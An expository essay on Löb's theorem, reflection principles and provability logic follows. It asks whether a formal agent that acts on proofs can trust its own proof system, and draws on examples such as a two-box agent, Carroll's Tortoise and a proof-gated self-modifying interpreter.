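# Whether a formal agent should act on what its own proof system proves: theorems already proved and theorems still to come

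## Proofs, truth and an agent that acts on theorems

Researchers in agent foundations, a field on the border of logic and decision theory, study idealised agents, which are programs simple enough that one can prove what they will do. Some of these agents choose their own actions by proving theorems. Such an agent searches a formal system, a fixed stock of axioms and rules, for a proof that one action turns out better than another, and acts when it finds one. It is then relying on a single theorem that it has already proved. Believing, before looking for any proof, that whatever its system proves is true would be a different matter. People do both and seldom notice the difference, but it is large for a formal agent. Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb published in 1955, shows that a consistent system of ordinary strength cannot prove in general that its own theorems are true.

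### Proofs that a machine can check

A formal theory T has a language, a set of axioms and some rules of inference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* adds the requirement that matters most for an agent, which is that a mechanical procedure can decide whether a given sentence is an axiom and whether a given step applies a rule correctly. A proof is a finite list of sentences, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier sentences by a rule. A machine can check the list without understanding it. "T proves P", written T ⊢ P, means only that such a list exists and ends in P.

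The usual example of T is Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard first-order theory of the natural numbers. Its language has symbols for zero, addition, multiplication and equality, a stroke for "the next number after", and the usual logical symbols. A few axioms fix how the stroke, addition and multiplication behave. The rest are induction axioms: if zero has a property, and the number after n has it whenever n does, then every number has it. PA has infinitely many induction axioms, one for each property that its language can express, but a machine can still check whether a given sentence is one of them.

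Suber points out in *Gödel's Proof* that systems of this power have an effective test for whether something is a proof, but usually none for whether something is a theorem. A machine can list all proofs in order of length and wait for one that ends in P. If P has a proof, the machine will eventually find it. If not, the search runs forever without ever showing that P has no proof. An agent that has to act at some point therefore needs a limit on how long it searches.

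### Turning proofs into numbers

PA's sentences are about numbers, not proofs, so it isn't obvious that PA can express anything about what PA proves. Kurt Gödel solved this problem for his incompleteness theorems of 1931 by giving each symbol a number and combining these into one number for a whole formula. Many numbering schemes work. The slides *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorem*, from a logic course at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, use one in which 39 stands for "for all", 5 for the variable x and 4 for the equals sign, and the symbols' numbers are written side by side. The axiom "for all x, x + 0 = x" becomes 3954178815199719199519. Each symbol's number in that string starts with a digit below 8, and any further digits are 8s or 9s, so one can recover the formula from the string.

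A proof is a finite list of formulas, so it can be given a code number in the same way. "n is the code of a proof of the sentence with code m" is then a relation between two numbers, written Prf(n, m). Because a machine can check proofs, for any two specific numbers PA proves Prf(n, m) if the relation holds and proves its negation if it does not.

The sentence □P abbreviates "there is a number y such that Prf(y, the code of P)", or "P is provable in T". The textbook chapter *The Unprovability of Consistency* warns that this abbreviation is slightly misleading, since □P contains only the numeral for P's code, not P itself. Because □P is an existence claim, PA can prove it whenever it is true, using any number that codes a proof of P. When □P is false, PA can prove that each particular number fails to code a proof of P, but it may not be able to prove this for all numbers at once.

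### Four things to keep apart

As a *sentence*, 2+2=4 is a string of symbols, written 0'' + 0'' = 0'''' in PA's notation. The false equation 0'' + 0'' = 0''''' is also a sentence.

Its *truth* concerns the numbers. Two and two make four, and they would do so if nobody had ever written down an axiom.

A *proof* of it is a list. PA has the axioms x + 0 = x and x + y' = (x + y)', and from these one gets, leaving out some routine substitutions:

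1. 0'' + 0 = 0''
2. 0'' + 0' = (0'' + 0)' = 0'''
3. 0'' + 0'' = (0'' + 0')' = 0''''

An agent that has this list has a concrete proof. It can go through the lines again if it has doubts.

Finally, PA has a sentence meaning *that 2+2=4 is provable*, written □(2+2=4). It means that some number, a very large one, codes a list like the one above. The list exists, so the sentence is true. □(2+2=5) is also a sentence of PA, and it is false unless PA is inconsistent.

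T ⊢ P also differs from □P. T ⊢ P is a statement about T made from outside it, while □P is a sentence in T's own language. Under the standard interpretation of arithmetic, □P is true exactly when T proves P. But only □P can be part of longer sentences of T, such as □P→P, "if P is provable, then P". Most of the problems with self-trust begin with the question of whether T proves such sentences.

### What T can prove about its own proofs

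For any T that contains PA, the box satisfies three rules that logicians call the derivability conditions. David Hilbert and Paul Bernays gave a first version in a 1939 textbook, and Löb later streamlined it.

- **D1.** If T ⊢ P, then T ⊢ □P. Whatever T proves, T also proves to be provable.
- **D2.** T ⊢ □(P→Q) → (□P→□Q). T proves that its theorems are closed under modus ponens, the step from "P" and "if P then Q" to "Q".
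- **D3.** T ⊢ □P → □□P. T proves that if P is provable, then it is provable that P is provable.

D1 holds because an actual proof has an actual code number, and T can verify by calculation that this number does what it should. For D2, take a proof of P→Q and a proof of P, put one after the other and add Q as a last line; T can carry out that reasoning about codes. D3 is the laborious one. It amounts to repeating the argument for D1 inside T, which takes about a dozen pages according to *The Unprovability of Consistency*. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has D2 and D3 the other way round.)

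D1 is a rule that leads from one theorem to another. It does not give T the sentence P→□P, "if P is true, then it is provable". As a general claim, P→□P is false, because Gödel's first incompleteness theorem shows that for any such T whose theorems are all true, there is a true sentence that T does not prove.

The opposite direction, □P→P, is also missing from the list, and it does not follow from the three conditions alone, as an exercise in *The Unprovability of Consistency* shows. If □P is read as "the code of P is the code of a sentence", all three conditions hold trivially, because every sentence is a sentence. Yet on this reading □(2+2=5) is true and 2+2=5 is false. The conditions describe how □ behaves under inference, but they do not guarantee that P is true whenever □P is.

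### Consistency and soundness

T is consistent if it proves no contradiction. In classical logic, this is equivalent to saying that T never proves both a sentence and its negation, or that at least one sentence has no proof in T. If ⊥ stands for an absurdity such as 0=1, then the arithmetical sentence ¬□⊥ ("0=1 is not provable") expresses T's consistency. This sentence is usually called Con(T).

One unprovable sentence is enough to make a classical theory T consistent because of explosion, the rule that a contradiction implies every sentence. If T proved both P and ¬P, it would also prove any other sentence Q, so no sentence would be unprovable.

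1. P and ¬P. (T proves both.)
2. P or Q. (From P, since "or" needs only one side to hold.)
3. Q. (From line 2 and ¬P, which excludes the other side.)

If T is inconsistent, it proves both that box A is better than box B and that box B is better than box A. It also proves Con(T), so a proof of Con(T) in T would be no evidence that T is consistent.

T is sound if everything it proves is true, which for arithmetic means true of the natural numbers. A sound theory is consistent, because a contradiction is never true, but a consistent theory can be unsound. If PA is consistent, then by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem it does not prove Con(PA), so adding the negation of Con(PA) to PA as a new axiom produces no contradiction. The enlarged theory is unsound, because its new axiom is the false sentence that some number codes a proof of 0=1 in PA. It proves that such a proof exists, although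 no search will ever find one.

1-consistency lies between the two. In terms of truth, it requires that T proves no false sentence asserting the existence of numbers with a mechanically checkable property. □P is such a sentence, so if T is 1-consistent and proves □P, then a proof of P exists.

### An agent with two boxes

The agents in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) have the simplest design. The designer writes each agent's goal as a sentence g, and the agent takes an action only if it can prove that the action implies g. *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, describes a similar design. The world is a program, the agent is a smaller program inside it, and the agent can read the source code of both. It looks for proofs, up to a set length, of statements of the form "if the agent does this, the world returns that much", and picks the action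 with the highest return it has found.

The running example uses an even simpler agent and two boxes from the discussion under another LessWrong post, *Trusting Yourself (Formally)*. Box A holds a nickel, and opening box B kills the agent. T is PA plus a description of the boxes and of what counts as better. The agent's program is as follows.

1. Go through the proofs of T in order of length, up to a fixed limit.
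2. On finding a proof of "A is better than B", open A. On finding a proof of "B is better than A", open B.
3. If the limit arrives first, open nothing.

The axioms include the description of the boxes, so there is a short proof of "A is better than B". The agent finds the proof, opens A and gets its nickel.

Step 2, the acting rule, is a line of the program, not a sentence of T. The agent's beliefs, if it has any, are the theorems it has proved, and none of them is about the reliability of proofs. The program compares the last line of a proof with two patterns and opens a box, without first looking for such a theorem.

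The example is greatly simplified, as *Trusting Yourself (Formally)* acknowledges: the environment is fixed, the agent knows its full description, and every fact about it is a mathematical fact. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* objects that in a real environment the agent's proofs would depend on assumed prior probabilities. That is a fair complaint about building such agents, but it matters less here because the difficulty with self-trust arises even when the agent knows everything about the boxes.

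Now let the agent consider a change to itself. Running the prover takes energy, and a cheap random guesser could choose the boxes instead. Why keep the prover? The post's author argues that the agent would need something like this sentence:

"If I prove that A is better than B, then A is better than B."

If P stands for "A is better than B", then □P→P means that if the prover proves P, P is true. One commenter under the post thought the agent need not believe this. The agent can work out what would happen if it replaced the prover with a guesser, find that its later choices would be random and mostly bad, and decline. Its trust in the prover would consist in how it uses the prover, and it would need no separate belief. The author replied that calling the prover useful for choosing boxes is the same as asserting □P→P. The commenter still could not see why an agent may simply deduce consequences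 when choosing between A and B, but must first vouch for its deductions when choosing between deducing and guessing.

I would not call either of them plainly wrong, if a choice between two known boxes is all there is.

The commenter's answer works there because the agent can prove today that A is better and see that a guesser might open B. It works less well for boxes whose contents the agent will learn only next week. No proof about those boxes exists yet, so the agent can rely only on a general expectation that its proofs will be right.

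Whether the agent *can* have that expectation is a separate matter. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) compares it with a claim about the Riemann hypothesis, an open conjecture about prime numbers. Someone with no idea whether the hypothesis is true would still happily grant that if it is provable, it is true. But by Löb's theorem, T can prove such a claim about a statement only if T also proves the statement itself. An agent could also do without the expectation. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) recalls that the logician Raymond Smullyan called such reasoners modest: they are confident of each particular belief for which they have a proof, but have no general confidence in their beliefs as a whole. The agent with the two boxes is modest in this sense, and it still gets its nickel.

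## Acting on a theorem that has already been proved

The agent with the two boxes opens A as soon as it holds a proof of "A is better than B". One might think it first needs to believe that proved sentences are true, or that it ought to act on them, but adding such a belief would not close the gap between having a proof and acting on it. Lewis Carroll, the author of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, showed this in a short dialogue published in 1895.

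### A rule that becomes a premise

In Carroll's *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, the Tortoise accepts two premises from Euclid: things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other, and two sides of a certain triangle are equal to the same thing. It does not yet accept the conclusion that the two sides are equal to each other. Achilles asks it to grant that if the two premises are true, the conclusion must be true. The Tortoise grants this and has him write it in his notebook as a third premise, but still does not accept the conclusion. Achilles then needs it to grant that if all three premises are true, the conclusion must be true, and this becomes a fourth premise. When the narrator returns some months later, they have written down a thousand and one steps, and the Tortoise expects several million more.

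According to Abeles and Moktefi (2017), in their introduction to *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, the dialogue appeared in the journal *Mind* and drew no reply in Carroll's lifetime, though philosophers of logic now treat it as a classic. The usual diagnosis is that the Tortoise has every premise it needs but never performs the inference. Adding a sentence that describes modus ponens doesn't perform it. Eliezer Yudkowsky's post *Created Already In Motion* (2008) makes the same point with a rock. One can add "X", "if X then Y" and any number of further conditionals to a rock's beliefs without getting Y, because nothing in the rock derives Y from them. The post then extends the argument to action. Even a mind that performs modus ponens gains nothing from beliefs about what to do when a toddler is on the train tracks, unless something in it turns such beliefs into movement.

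The same thing happens with the boxes. Suppose the designer deletes step 2 of the agent's program, the acting rule, and gives T a new axiom instead, "if A is better than B, then A is the box to open". The prover derives "A is the box to open", then goes on to the next proof, because no line of the program connects that sentence with a box. If the designer added an axiom about what to do with boxes that are "to open", they would be in Achilles' position. Some line of code has to open the box when a sentence of a certain form is proved, and that line makes the extra axiom unnecessary.

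Carroll's regress shows that the acting rule has to be a step in the agent's program rather than another of its beliefs. It does not show that the rule is a good one, since an agent programmed to open the worse box would need no further belief either. The designer who writes step 2 presumably has reasons to think that T's theorems about boxes are true, but the program runs without those reasons.

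### One proof at a time

Suppose the agent does want some backing from T before it acts. It holds a particular proof, whose code is the number n, and it asks whether T proves

Prf(n, P) → P,

For every particular number n and every sentence P, PA proves "if n codes a proof of P, then P". (Prf(n, P) is short for this relation between n and the code of P.) Nogina (2014) gives a two-case argument for this in *On a Hierarchy of Reflection Principles in Peano Arithmetic*.

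1. n codes a proof of P. Then P is a theorem of PA. A conditional whose second half is a theorem is itself a theorem, so PA proves Prf(n, P) → P.
2. n does not code a proof of P. Proof-checking is mechanical, so PA can carry out the check and prove ¬Prf(n, P). A conditional whose first half PA refutes is also a theorem, so again PA proves Prf(n, P) → P.

The argument does not assume that PA is sound or consistent. The agent can run the checker on n to find out which case it is in, and can then write out the proof of the conditional itself.

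The three-line proof of 2+2=4 given earlier has a code, k. PA proves "if k codes a proof of 2+2=4, then 2+2=4", by the first case. It also proves "if k codes a proof of 2+2=5, then 2+2=5", because it can verify that k doesn't code a proof of 2+2=5, which makes the conditional true.

A sceptic could fairly object that this backing is worth very little. In the first case, PA proves the conditional by first proving P, so anyone who doubted P because they doubted PA will doubt the conditional for the same reason. An inconsistent system would also prove all the same conditionals. The agent gets only a sentence in T that links this proof to the truth of its conclusion, though it needs no general claim about T to get it.

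### Why all the cases do not add up

□P → P, "if some number codes a proof of P, then P", looks like a small step from here. It is in fact equivalent to a statement about all numbers:

for every y, Prf(y, P) → P.

The two statements are equivalent by ordinary logic, just as "If any guest is allergic to nuts, the cook leaves them out" means the same as "For every guest, if that guest is allergic to nuts, the cook leaves them out". So although PA proves the conditional for 0, 1, 2 and every other individual number, by Löb's theorem it proves the statement about all numbers only if it also proves P.

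The case where P is 0=1 is the easiest to picture. If PA is consistent, it can prove for each particular number that the number doesn't code a proof of 0=1, but it can't prove Con(PA), the statement that no number does. Each number requires a separate calculation, and a finite proof can contain only finitely many calculations. A proof of Con(PA) would therefore need a general argument that covers every number, and PA's axioms are too weak to provide one.

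Nonstandard models explain what goes wrong. A model of PA is any collection of objects, with an addition and a multiplication, in which all of PA's axioms hold. The ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2, … form one model, but there are others. To show this, we can add to PA a new name c and the infinitely many axioms "c is greater than 0", "c is greater than 1", "c is greater than 2", …. A proof of a contradiction could use only finitely many of these axioms, and any finite number of them hold if c names a large enough ordinary number. So the enlarged theory is consistent, and by Gödel's completeness theorem it has a model. In that model, c is greater than every ordinary number. Logicians call such an element nonstandard.

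PA can't exclude these elements. If a formula of its language were true of exactly the ordinary ones, then zero would satisfy it, and so would the successor of any element that did. By induction, everything in the model would satisfy it, including c.

The theory PA + ¬Con(PA) is consistent if PA is, so it has a model. Some element e of that model satisfies Prf(e, 0=1), although 0=1 is false there, as it is in every model of PA. This e is not an ordinary number, because PA proves ¬Prf(n, 0=1) for every ordinary number n. It is nonstandard, and the "proof" it codes is longer than any finite string of symbols, so nobody could write it out. But PA still can't prove "for every y, if y codes a proof of 0=1, then 0=1", because that sentence fails at e in this model, and PA proves only what holds in all of its models.

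An agent that acts on proofs it has found never encounters e, because its search returns a finite list of lines that it can check one by one, and the code of such a list is an ordinary number. The obstacle to believing □P → P comes from "proofs" that no agent could obtain.

One way to keep them out is to state a limit. Suppose the agent with the boxes searches only up to code number N. For any particular N, PA proves "if some number up to N codes a proof of P, then P", because it proves the conditional for each of 0, 1, 2, …, N. In this sense the agent can establish in advance that whatever its own search proves about the two boxes is true. But the obvious proof deals with every candidate up to N in turn, so the agent has done the search before it has finished justifying it.

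### What the agent can know beforehand

PA proves the conditionals one at a time. It can also prove, in a single theorem, *that* it proves them all:

for every y, □(Prf(y, P) → P).

Inside the box, y stands for the numeral of the number y. Logicians call this statement the small reflection principle. Kolmakov (2019), in *Local reflection, definable elements and 1-provability*, states that elementary arithmetic, a theory much weaker than PA, proves the principle for any T that extends elementary arithmetic. The proof takes any number y and repeats the two cases from above inside the theory.

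1. If Prf(y, P), then P is provable, by the definition of □P. So the conditional Prf(y, P) → P is provable too, with one more line of logic.
2. If not, a mechanical check of y has a negative result. The theory proves that T can prove the results of all such checks, a fact known as provable Σ₁-completeness, which also yields the third derivability condition. So ¬Prf(y, P) is provable, and the conditional with it.

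*A small reflection principle for bounded arithmetic* (1994) proves a version of the result for bounded arithmetic, which is weaker and limits induction so severely that it cannot prove that 2ˣ exists for every x. The second case is not available there in the same form, so the proof takes a different route. The provable sentence in this version covers every y up to a given x at once, like the agent's search up to N.

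The agent doesn't know which proofs it will find next week. But from the small reflection principle, it already knows that for any proof it finds, T proves the sentence "if this is a proof of φ, then φ", where φ is the proof's conclusion.

This is still knowledge about what will be *provable*. The small reflection principle differs from "for every y, Prf(y, P) → P" only by a box, and the agent can't simply delete the box, because going from "provable" to "true" is the step in question. Kolmakov's paper shows how strong this step is. Over elementary arithmetic, letting the agent go from "each instance of this formula is provable" to "every instance is true", for all formulas, is equivalent to the uniform reflection schema, which asserts for every formula φ and all x that if φ(x) is provable then φ(x). The schema includes every sentence □P → P and more.

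### Running a check and hearing about one

Nogina's paper also covers an agent that has not checked the proof itself. Say it knows only that PA proves "n codes a proof of P", and wants to conclude P. It would then rely on sentences of the form

□Prf(n, P) → P.

These differ from the harmless conditionals by one box around the check, and PA doesn't prove all of them. Together they are exactly as strong as Con(PA). To see why they imply Con(PA), let P be 0=1 and let n be a number that codes no proof of it. PA then proves ¬Prf(n, 0=1). If PA were inconsistent, it would prove every sentence, including Prf(n, 0=1), and the displayed sentence would then imply 0=1. The displayed sentence therefore implies that PA is consistent.

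An agent that runs the checker on n needs no assumption about PA's consistency. If it knows only that PA proves the check would succeed, it must assume that PA is consistent. With two boxes in front of the check, it must assume that PA does not prove its own inconsistency, and each further box requires a stronger assumption of the same kind. Nogina shows that no two of these assumptions are equivalent and that all of them are weaker than the full schema □P → P.

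### Untrusted provers and small checkers

Since the check carries all the weight, it doesn't matter where a proof comes from. Finding proofs is hard and calls for elaborate programs that nobody fully understands, while a short program can check them. Kumar and Fallenstein (2017), in *Applying Formal Verification to Reflective Reasoning*, built an agent design on this difference. A "suggester", which may be arbitrarily complicated and which nobody has to trust, puts forward a command together with a proof that the command is no worse than a default. A simple "verifier" checks the proof. If the proof passes, the agent carries out the command, and otherwise it does the default. The acting rule is the "if" in that program, as it is in the agent with the boxes. (When such an agent builds another one of the same design, it has to reason about proofs that it hasn't seen, which is a harder problem.)

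Since the 1970s, software for mathematical proofs has followed the same plan, named after LCF (Logic for Computable Functions), a proof checker that Robin Milner described in a 1972 Stanford report. Its successor, Edinburgh LCF, introduced a special data type for theorems later in the decade. Only a small core of the program, the kernel, can create theorems, and it contains one function for each axiom or rule of inference. The function for modus ponens takes a theorem "P" and a theorem "if P then Q" and returns the theorem "Q". This function is running code that carries out the inference, which the Tortoise lacked. Users can write their own proof-search programs around the kernel. A faulty one may fail to find a proof, but it can't produce a false theorem as long as the kernel is correct, because it must use the kernel to make theorems.

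Other systems, such as Lean and Rocq, instead have the search program write out a complete proof object, which the kernel then checks. In each case the user still relies on the kernel having no bugs and on the logic it implements, but the size of the search program doesn't affect either.

### A program that rewrites its own interpreter

Nada Amin, a computer scientist at Harvard, applies this plan to programs that modify themselves. Amin's invited paper for the logic conference LICS, *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (2026), starts from "reflective" programming languages, in which a program can inspect and change the rules by which it runs. This is a different sense of the word from the one in "reflection schema". In a reflective tower, an interpreter at level 1 runs the user's program at level 0, an interpreter at level 2 runs the one at level 1, and so on. A program can reach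 up one level and replace part of the interpreter that runs it.

Such languages got a reputation for being impossible to reason about. Amin cites Mitchell Wand, who showed that in one setting, unrestricted access of this kind invalidates nearly all equations between programs. Two programs are safely interchangeable there only if they are identical except for their variable names.

Amin's remedy has three parts. The *substrate* is the system that changes, here the tower. A *proposer*, which may be a person, a search procedure or a language model, submits a change with evidence for it. The *gate* checks the evidence and admits or refuses the change. In the main example, the evidence is a Lean proof that the change is a conservative extension, meaning that whatever worked before still gives the same result.

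The tower's programs put the operator first, so (+ 1 2) evaluates to 3. The expression (2 3 4) has a number where the operator should be and initially has no value. One proposed change makes a number in that position multiply the numbers after it, so that (2 3 4) evaluates to 24 while (+ 1 2) still evaluates to 3. The proposer can supply the Lean proof, and the gate accepts the change.

Another proposal would double every numerical result, so (+ 1 2) would return 6. A test in *lean-emerald*, Amin's simplified rebuild of the tower, confirms this when run with the gate open. The change is not a conservative extension, so no valid proof that it is one exists, and the kernel rejects it before it can affect any running program. The kernel would also reject a harmless change that nobody had proved harmless, because the gate tests whether a proof is present.

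The resulting guarantee is narrower than "safe self-modification" might suggest. In *lean-emerald*, it covers programs that do not themselves alter the tower. If such a program finished with some value before the admitted changes, it finishes with the same value after them, however many there are. The theorem doesn't cover programs that used to fail, such as (2 3 4). A change that made (2 3 4) evaluate to 7 would be just as conservative as multiplication. Whether a change is useful is up to the proposer.

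The general theorem about the gate applies to changes that *are* conservative extensions and establishes that they remain so when combined. Each proposed change must come with its own Lean proof that it is a conservative extension, and the kernel checks that proof when the change is submitted. So although the theorem holds before anyone has proposed a change, relying on it isn't quite the same as trusting future proofs in advance.

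The gate's policy, the condition that a change has to meet, is itself part of the tower, and a program can replace it by going through the gate one level up. In another version of the tower, *lean-grey*, the safety theorem assumes that every policy in the tower, and every policy a program could install, is sound. Without that assumption the theorem is false, because a policy that accepts everything lets a program install a change that makes all the built-in operations return 0. The assumption comes from outside the tower. According to the project's notes, each level can verify changes to the level below it but not to itself, which the notes compare with the limits that logicians know from reflection principles. Nobody has yet proved a theorem about the tower that makes this comparison precise.

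## Believing in advance that every proof will be right

An agent that will meet new boxes next week would benefit from a general assurance today that its proofs about them will be right. The natural way to express this assurance is the reflection schema, which contains the sentence □P→P, "if P is provable in T, then P", for every sentence P of T's language. *Predicativity through transfinite reflection* (2014) calls this schema local reflection. If T is sound, every instance is true.

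T proves □P→P for free whenever it already proves P. Löb's theorem says that a theory like PA proves no other instances.

### Löb's theorem, line by line

The question behind the theorem came from the logician Leon Henkin. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* recounts, Henkin asked in 1952 about a sentence H that is equivalent to its own provability, so that PA proves H ↔ □H. Gödel had studied the opposite kind of sentence, one equivalent to its own *un*provability, which turns out to be unprovable and therefore true. Henkin's sentence is harder to judge. It could be provable and true, or unprovable and false, and neither option looks absurd. Löb's answer, three years later, was a general result:

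If T ⊢ □P→P, then T ⊢ P.

Half of the equivalence that defines H is □H→H. So T proves H, and H is true.

The proof needs a sentence that refers to itself, and Gödel's diagonal lemma supplies one. For any formula F(x) about numbers, there is a sentence S such that T proves that S is equivalent to F applied to S's own code. Applying the lemma to the formula "if x codes a provable sentence, then P" gives a sentence L that amounts to "if this sentence is provable, then P".

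Now suppose that T proves □P→P. T also meets the three derivability conditions from the first section. If T proves a sentence, it also proves that the sentence is provable (D1). T proves that if an implication and its antecedent are provable, so is the consequent (D2), and that whatever is provable is provably provable (D3).

1. T ⊢ L ↔ (□L→P). (Diagonal lemma.)
2. T ⊢ L → (□L→P). (Half of line 1.)
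3. T ⊢ □(L → (□L→P)). (D1, from line 2.)
4. T ⊢ □L → □(□L→P). (D2, from line 3.)
5. T ⊢ □(□L→P) → (□□L→□P). (D2.)
6. T ⊢ □L → (□□L→□P). (Lines 4 and 5.)
7. T ⊢ □L → □□L. (D3.)
8. T ⊢ □L → □P. (Lines 6 and 7.)
9. T ⊢ □P → P. (The supposition.)
10. T ⊢ □L → P. (Lines 8 and 9.)
11. T ⊢ L. (Lines 1 and 10, since L is equivalent to what line 10 states.)
12. T ⊢ □L. (D1, from line 11.)
13. T ⊢ P. (Lines 10 and 12.)

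The first eight lines hold for any P, plausible or not. The proof first uses the supposition at line 9 and reaches P four lines later.

Löb's theorem can also help with proofs. A commenter under the LessWrong post *Löb's theorem simply shows that Peano arithmetic cannot prove its own soundness* compares it to complete induction, in which someone proving a claim about a number may assume it for all smaller numbers. Someone proving P in PA may likewise assume □P, because a proof of □P→P in PA is enough to show that PA proves P.

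Arbital's *Löb's theorem* points out that the theorem holds for every predicate that satisfies the derivability conditions, so another definition of provability avoids the result only if it breaks one of them. Löb showed that PA proves a version of the theorem about itself, □(□P→P)→□P. In 1976 Robert Solovay proved that adding this formula as an axiom to the basic logic of □ gives everything that PA can prove about its own provability using only □ and connectives such as "and", "not" and "if", so PA has no further principles of this kind.

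### Gödel's second theorem, and 2+2=5

When P is the contradiction ⊥, the instance is □⊥→⊥, which means "if ⊥ is provable, then ⊥". Since ⊥ is false, this is equivalent to ¬□⊥, or Con(T). By Löb's theorem, if T proves Con(T), then T proves ⊥. So a consistent T does not prove Con(T), which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

Conversely, Löb's theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Suppose that T proves □P→P, and add ¬P to T as an axiom. The enlarged theory proves ¬□P, "T does not prove P". But if T does not prove P, then adding ¬P to T creates no contradiction, and T can prove this implication. The enlarged theory therefore proves its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem it is inconsistent, so T proves P.

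Now let T prove the whole reflection schema for itself.

1. T ⊢ □(2+2=5) → 2+2=5. (An instance of the schema.)
2. T ⊢ 2+2=5. (Löb's theorem.)
3. T ⊢ ¬(2+2=5). (A short calculation.)
4. T proves every sentence. (Explosion.)

A single instance is enough to cause the problem, even one that looks harmless. "If 2+2=5 is provable, then 2+2=5" is true if PA is consistent, because 2+2=5 is then not provable. In the box example, the fatal instance could be "if it is provable that B is better than A, then B is better than A". T would then also prove that B, the lethal box, is better, and the agent acts on whichever proof comes up first.

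### A proof that 2=1

*The Cartoon Guide to Löb's Theorem*, which Yudkowsky posted in 2008, presents the proof as a ten-step cartoon and then gives a puzzle that uses the deduction theorem. This is a standard result of classical logic: if T together with an extra premise H proves F, then T alone proves H→F.

1. By Löb's theorem, whenever we have □C→C, we can prove C.
2. So by the deduction theorem, (□C→C)→C.
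3. (X→Y)→Y implies ¬X→Y. So ¬□C→C.
4. Nobody can prove that 2=1. Therefore 2=1.

The third step is sound. If X is false, then X→Y is automatically true, and (X→Y)→Y then gives Y.

The argument goes wrong before its last step, although several commenters placed the error there, saying that nobody can be sure PA doesn't prove 2=1. If PA proved ¬□(2=1)→2=1, it would also prove □(2=1), because it proves that 2=1 is false. PA would then prove its own inconsistency.

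The mistake is in the second step. The deduction theorem requires a proof of C from PA *plus the premise* □C→C, whereas Löb's theorem tells us what follows when PA *proves* □C→C. Suppose we add the premise to PA and try to run the thirteen lines in the enlarged theory. Everything works up to line 11, and the enlarged theory does prove L. Line 12 uses D1 to put a box in front of L, but D1 applies only to theorems of PA, and L has so far been proved only with the extra premise. □L still means "L is provable in PA", so getting it from L would require L→□L, the step from "true" to "provable", which PA doesn't have in general.

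Two commenters, Larry D'Anna and Douglas Knight, found the error in the corresponding step of the cartoon, the eighth, and Yudkowsky confirmed their answer.

If C is 2=1, the added premise is equivalent to Con(PA), so the enlarged theory is PA + Con(PA). If PA is sound, this theory is sound too and doesn't prove 2=1, which it would have to do for the deduction theorem to apply.

One *can* use the deduction theorem if the premise is □(□C→C), "PA proves □C→C". This premise starts with a box, so D3 provides the second box that the proof needs later. The result is □(□C→C)→□C, the version of Löb's theorem that PA proves about itself. Substituting 2=1 for C gives the true statement "if PA proves its own consistency, PA proves that 2=1".

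The same mistake is easy to make without any puzzle. In the comments on *Löb's theorem simply shows that Peano arithmetic cannot prove its own soundness*, the post's author tried to show that consistency implies soundness. He or she argued that if a theory is unsound, it proves some false P, so ¬P is true and therefore provable, which makes the theory inconsistent. A commenter objected to the step from "¬P is true" to "¬P is provable", and gave PA + ¬Con(PA) as an example of a theory that is consistent but unsound.

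### What "asserting its own soundness" can mean

Yudkowsky's post introduces the theorem as showing that a mathematical system "cannot assert its own soundness without becoming inconsistent". Whether this is right depends on what the box refers to.

The reflection schema for PA adds to PA the axiom □P → P for each sentence P, where □P still means "PA proves P". If PA is sound, all the new axioms are true, so the enlarged theory is sound. It is also strictly stronger than PA, because it proves Con(PA).

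A result that Kolmakov cites as Feferman's theorem shows that every instance of the schema follows from PA together with true sentences of one simple kind, those stating that every number passes some mechanical check. If PA proves P, it also proves □P→P. If it doesn't, then "no number codes a proof of P" is a true sentence of the simple kind, and □P→P follows from it because □P is false. The schema therefore adds only the information that certain searches for proofs will never succeed. The enlarged theory is consistent if PA is 1-consistent, meaning that PA never proves that some number passes a mechanical check when no number does.

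Consistency alone would not be enough. Let S be PA + ¬Con(PA), which is consistent if PA is. S proves that PA is inconsistent and, since every PA proof is also a proof in S, that S is inconsistent too. The schema for S contains "if S proves 0=1, then 0=1", so adding it to S immediately gives a proof of 0=1.

**A theory whose schema refers to itself.** Now let the box mean "provable in this very theory, new axioms included". The logician Aatu Koskensilta gave a small example on LessWrong in 2023. By the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence A such that PA proves

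A ↔ Con(PA + A).

PA + A is then a theory with an axiom that amounts to "this theory is consistent". It proves its own consistency, so by Gödel's second theorem it is inconsistent, and PA therefore refutes A. Koskensilta remarked that A might look like an arbitrary claim about whether a certain equation has whole-number solutions, and that nobody would guess from reading it that it was about consistency.

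The full schema can be made to refer to itself in a similar way. In *Reflection Principles and Proof Speed-up*, a 2007 thread on the Foundations of Mathematics mailing list, one contributor noted that such a theory would be inconsistent by Löb's theorem but that formulating it "isn't entirely trivial". A reply formulated it using the recursion theorem, a result from computability theory that lets a program use its own code. The program decides which sentences are axioms. It accepts the axioms of PA and every sentence of the form "if P is derivable from the sentences that this program accepts, then P". The resulting theory is well defined but inconsistent, so it proves false statements such as 2+2=5.

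This also explains why the 2=1 puzzle is so tempting. If the box in its premise had referred to the enlarged theory instead of PA, line 12 would have been legitimate and the conclusion would have followed.

PA contains no reflection schema for itself and is no worse without one. An agent that uses PA can still prove theorems and act on them.

PA even proves a good deal about its own reliability. *Current research on Gödel's incompleteness theorems* (2020) recalls Andrzej Mostowski's result that PA, and every consistent extension of PA in the same language, proves the consistency of each finite part of itself. From this one can get reflection for finite parts. Let S be finitely many axioms of PA, and P any sentence that PA does not prove. By Mostowski's result, PA + ¬P proves that S + ¬P is consistent, which means that S does not prove P. So PA proves "if S proves P, then P". (If PA does prove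 P, the conditional is a theorem anyway.)

Suppose the agent decides today that all of next week's proofs will use only axioms from some finite list, perhaps the first million instances of induction. Then, for any sentence about next week's boxes, the agent can prove today in PA that if the sentence has a proof from those axioms, it is true. The agent can therefore trust these proofs in advance without going through the candidates first, as a limit on proof length would require.

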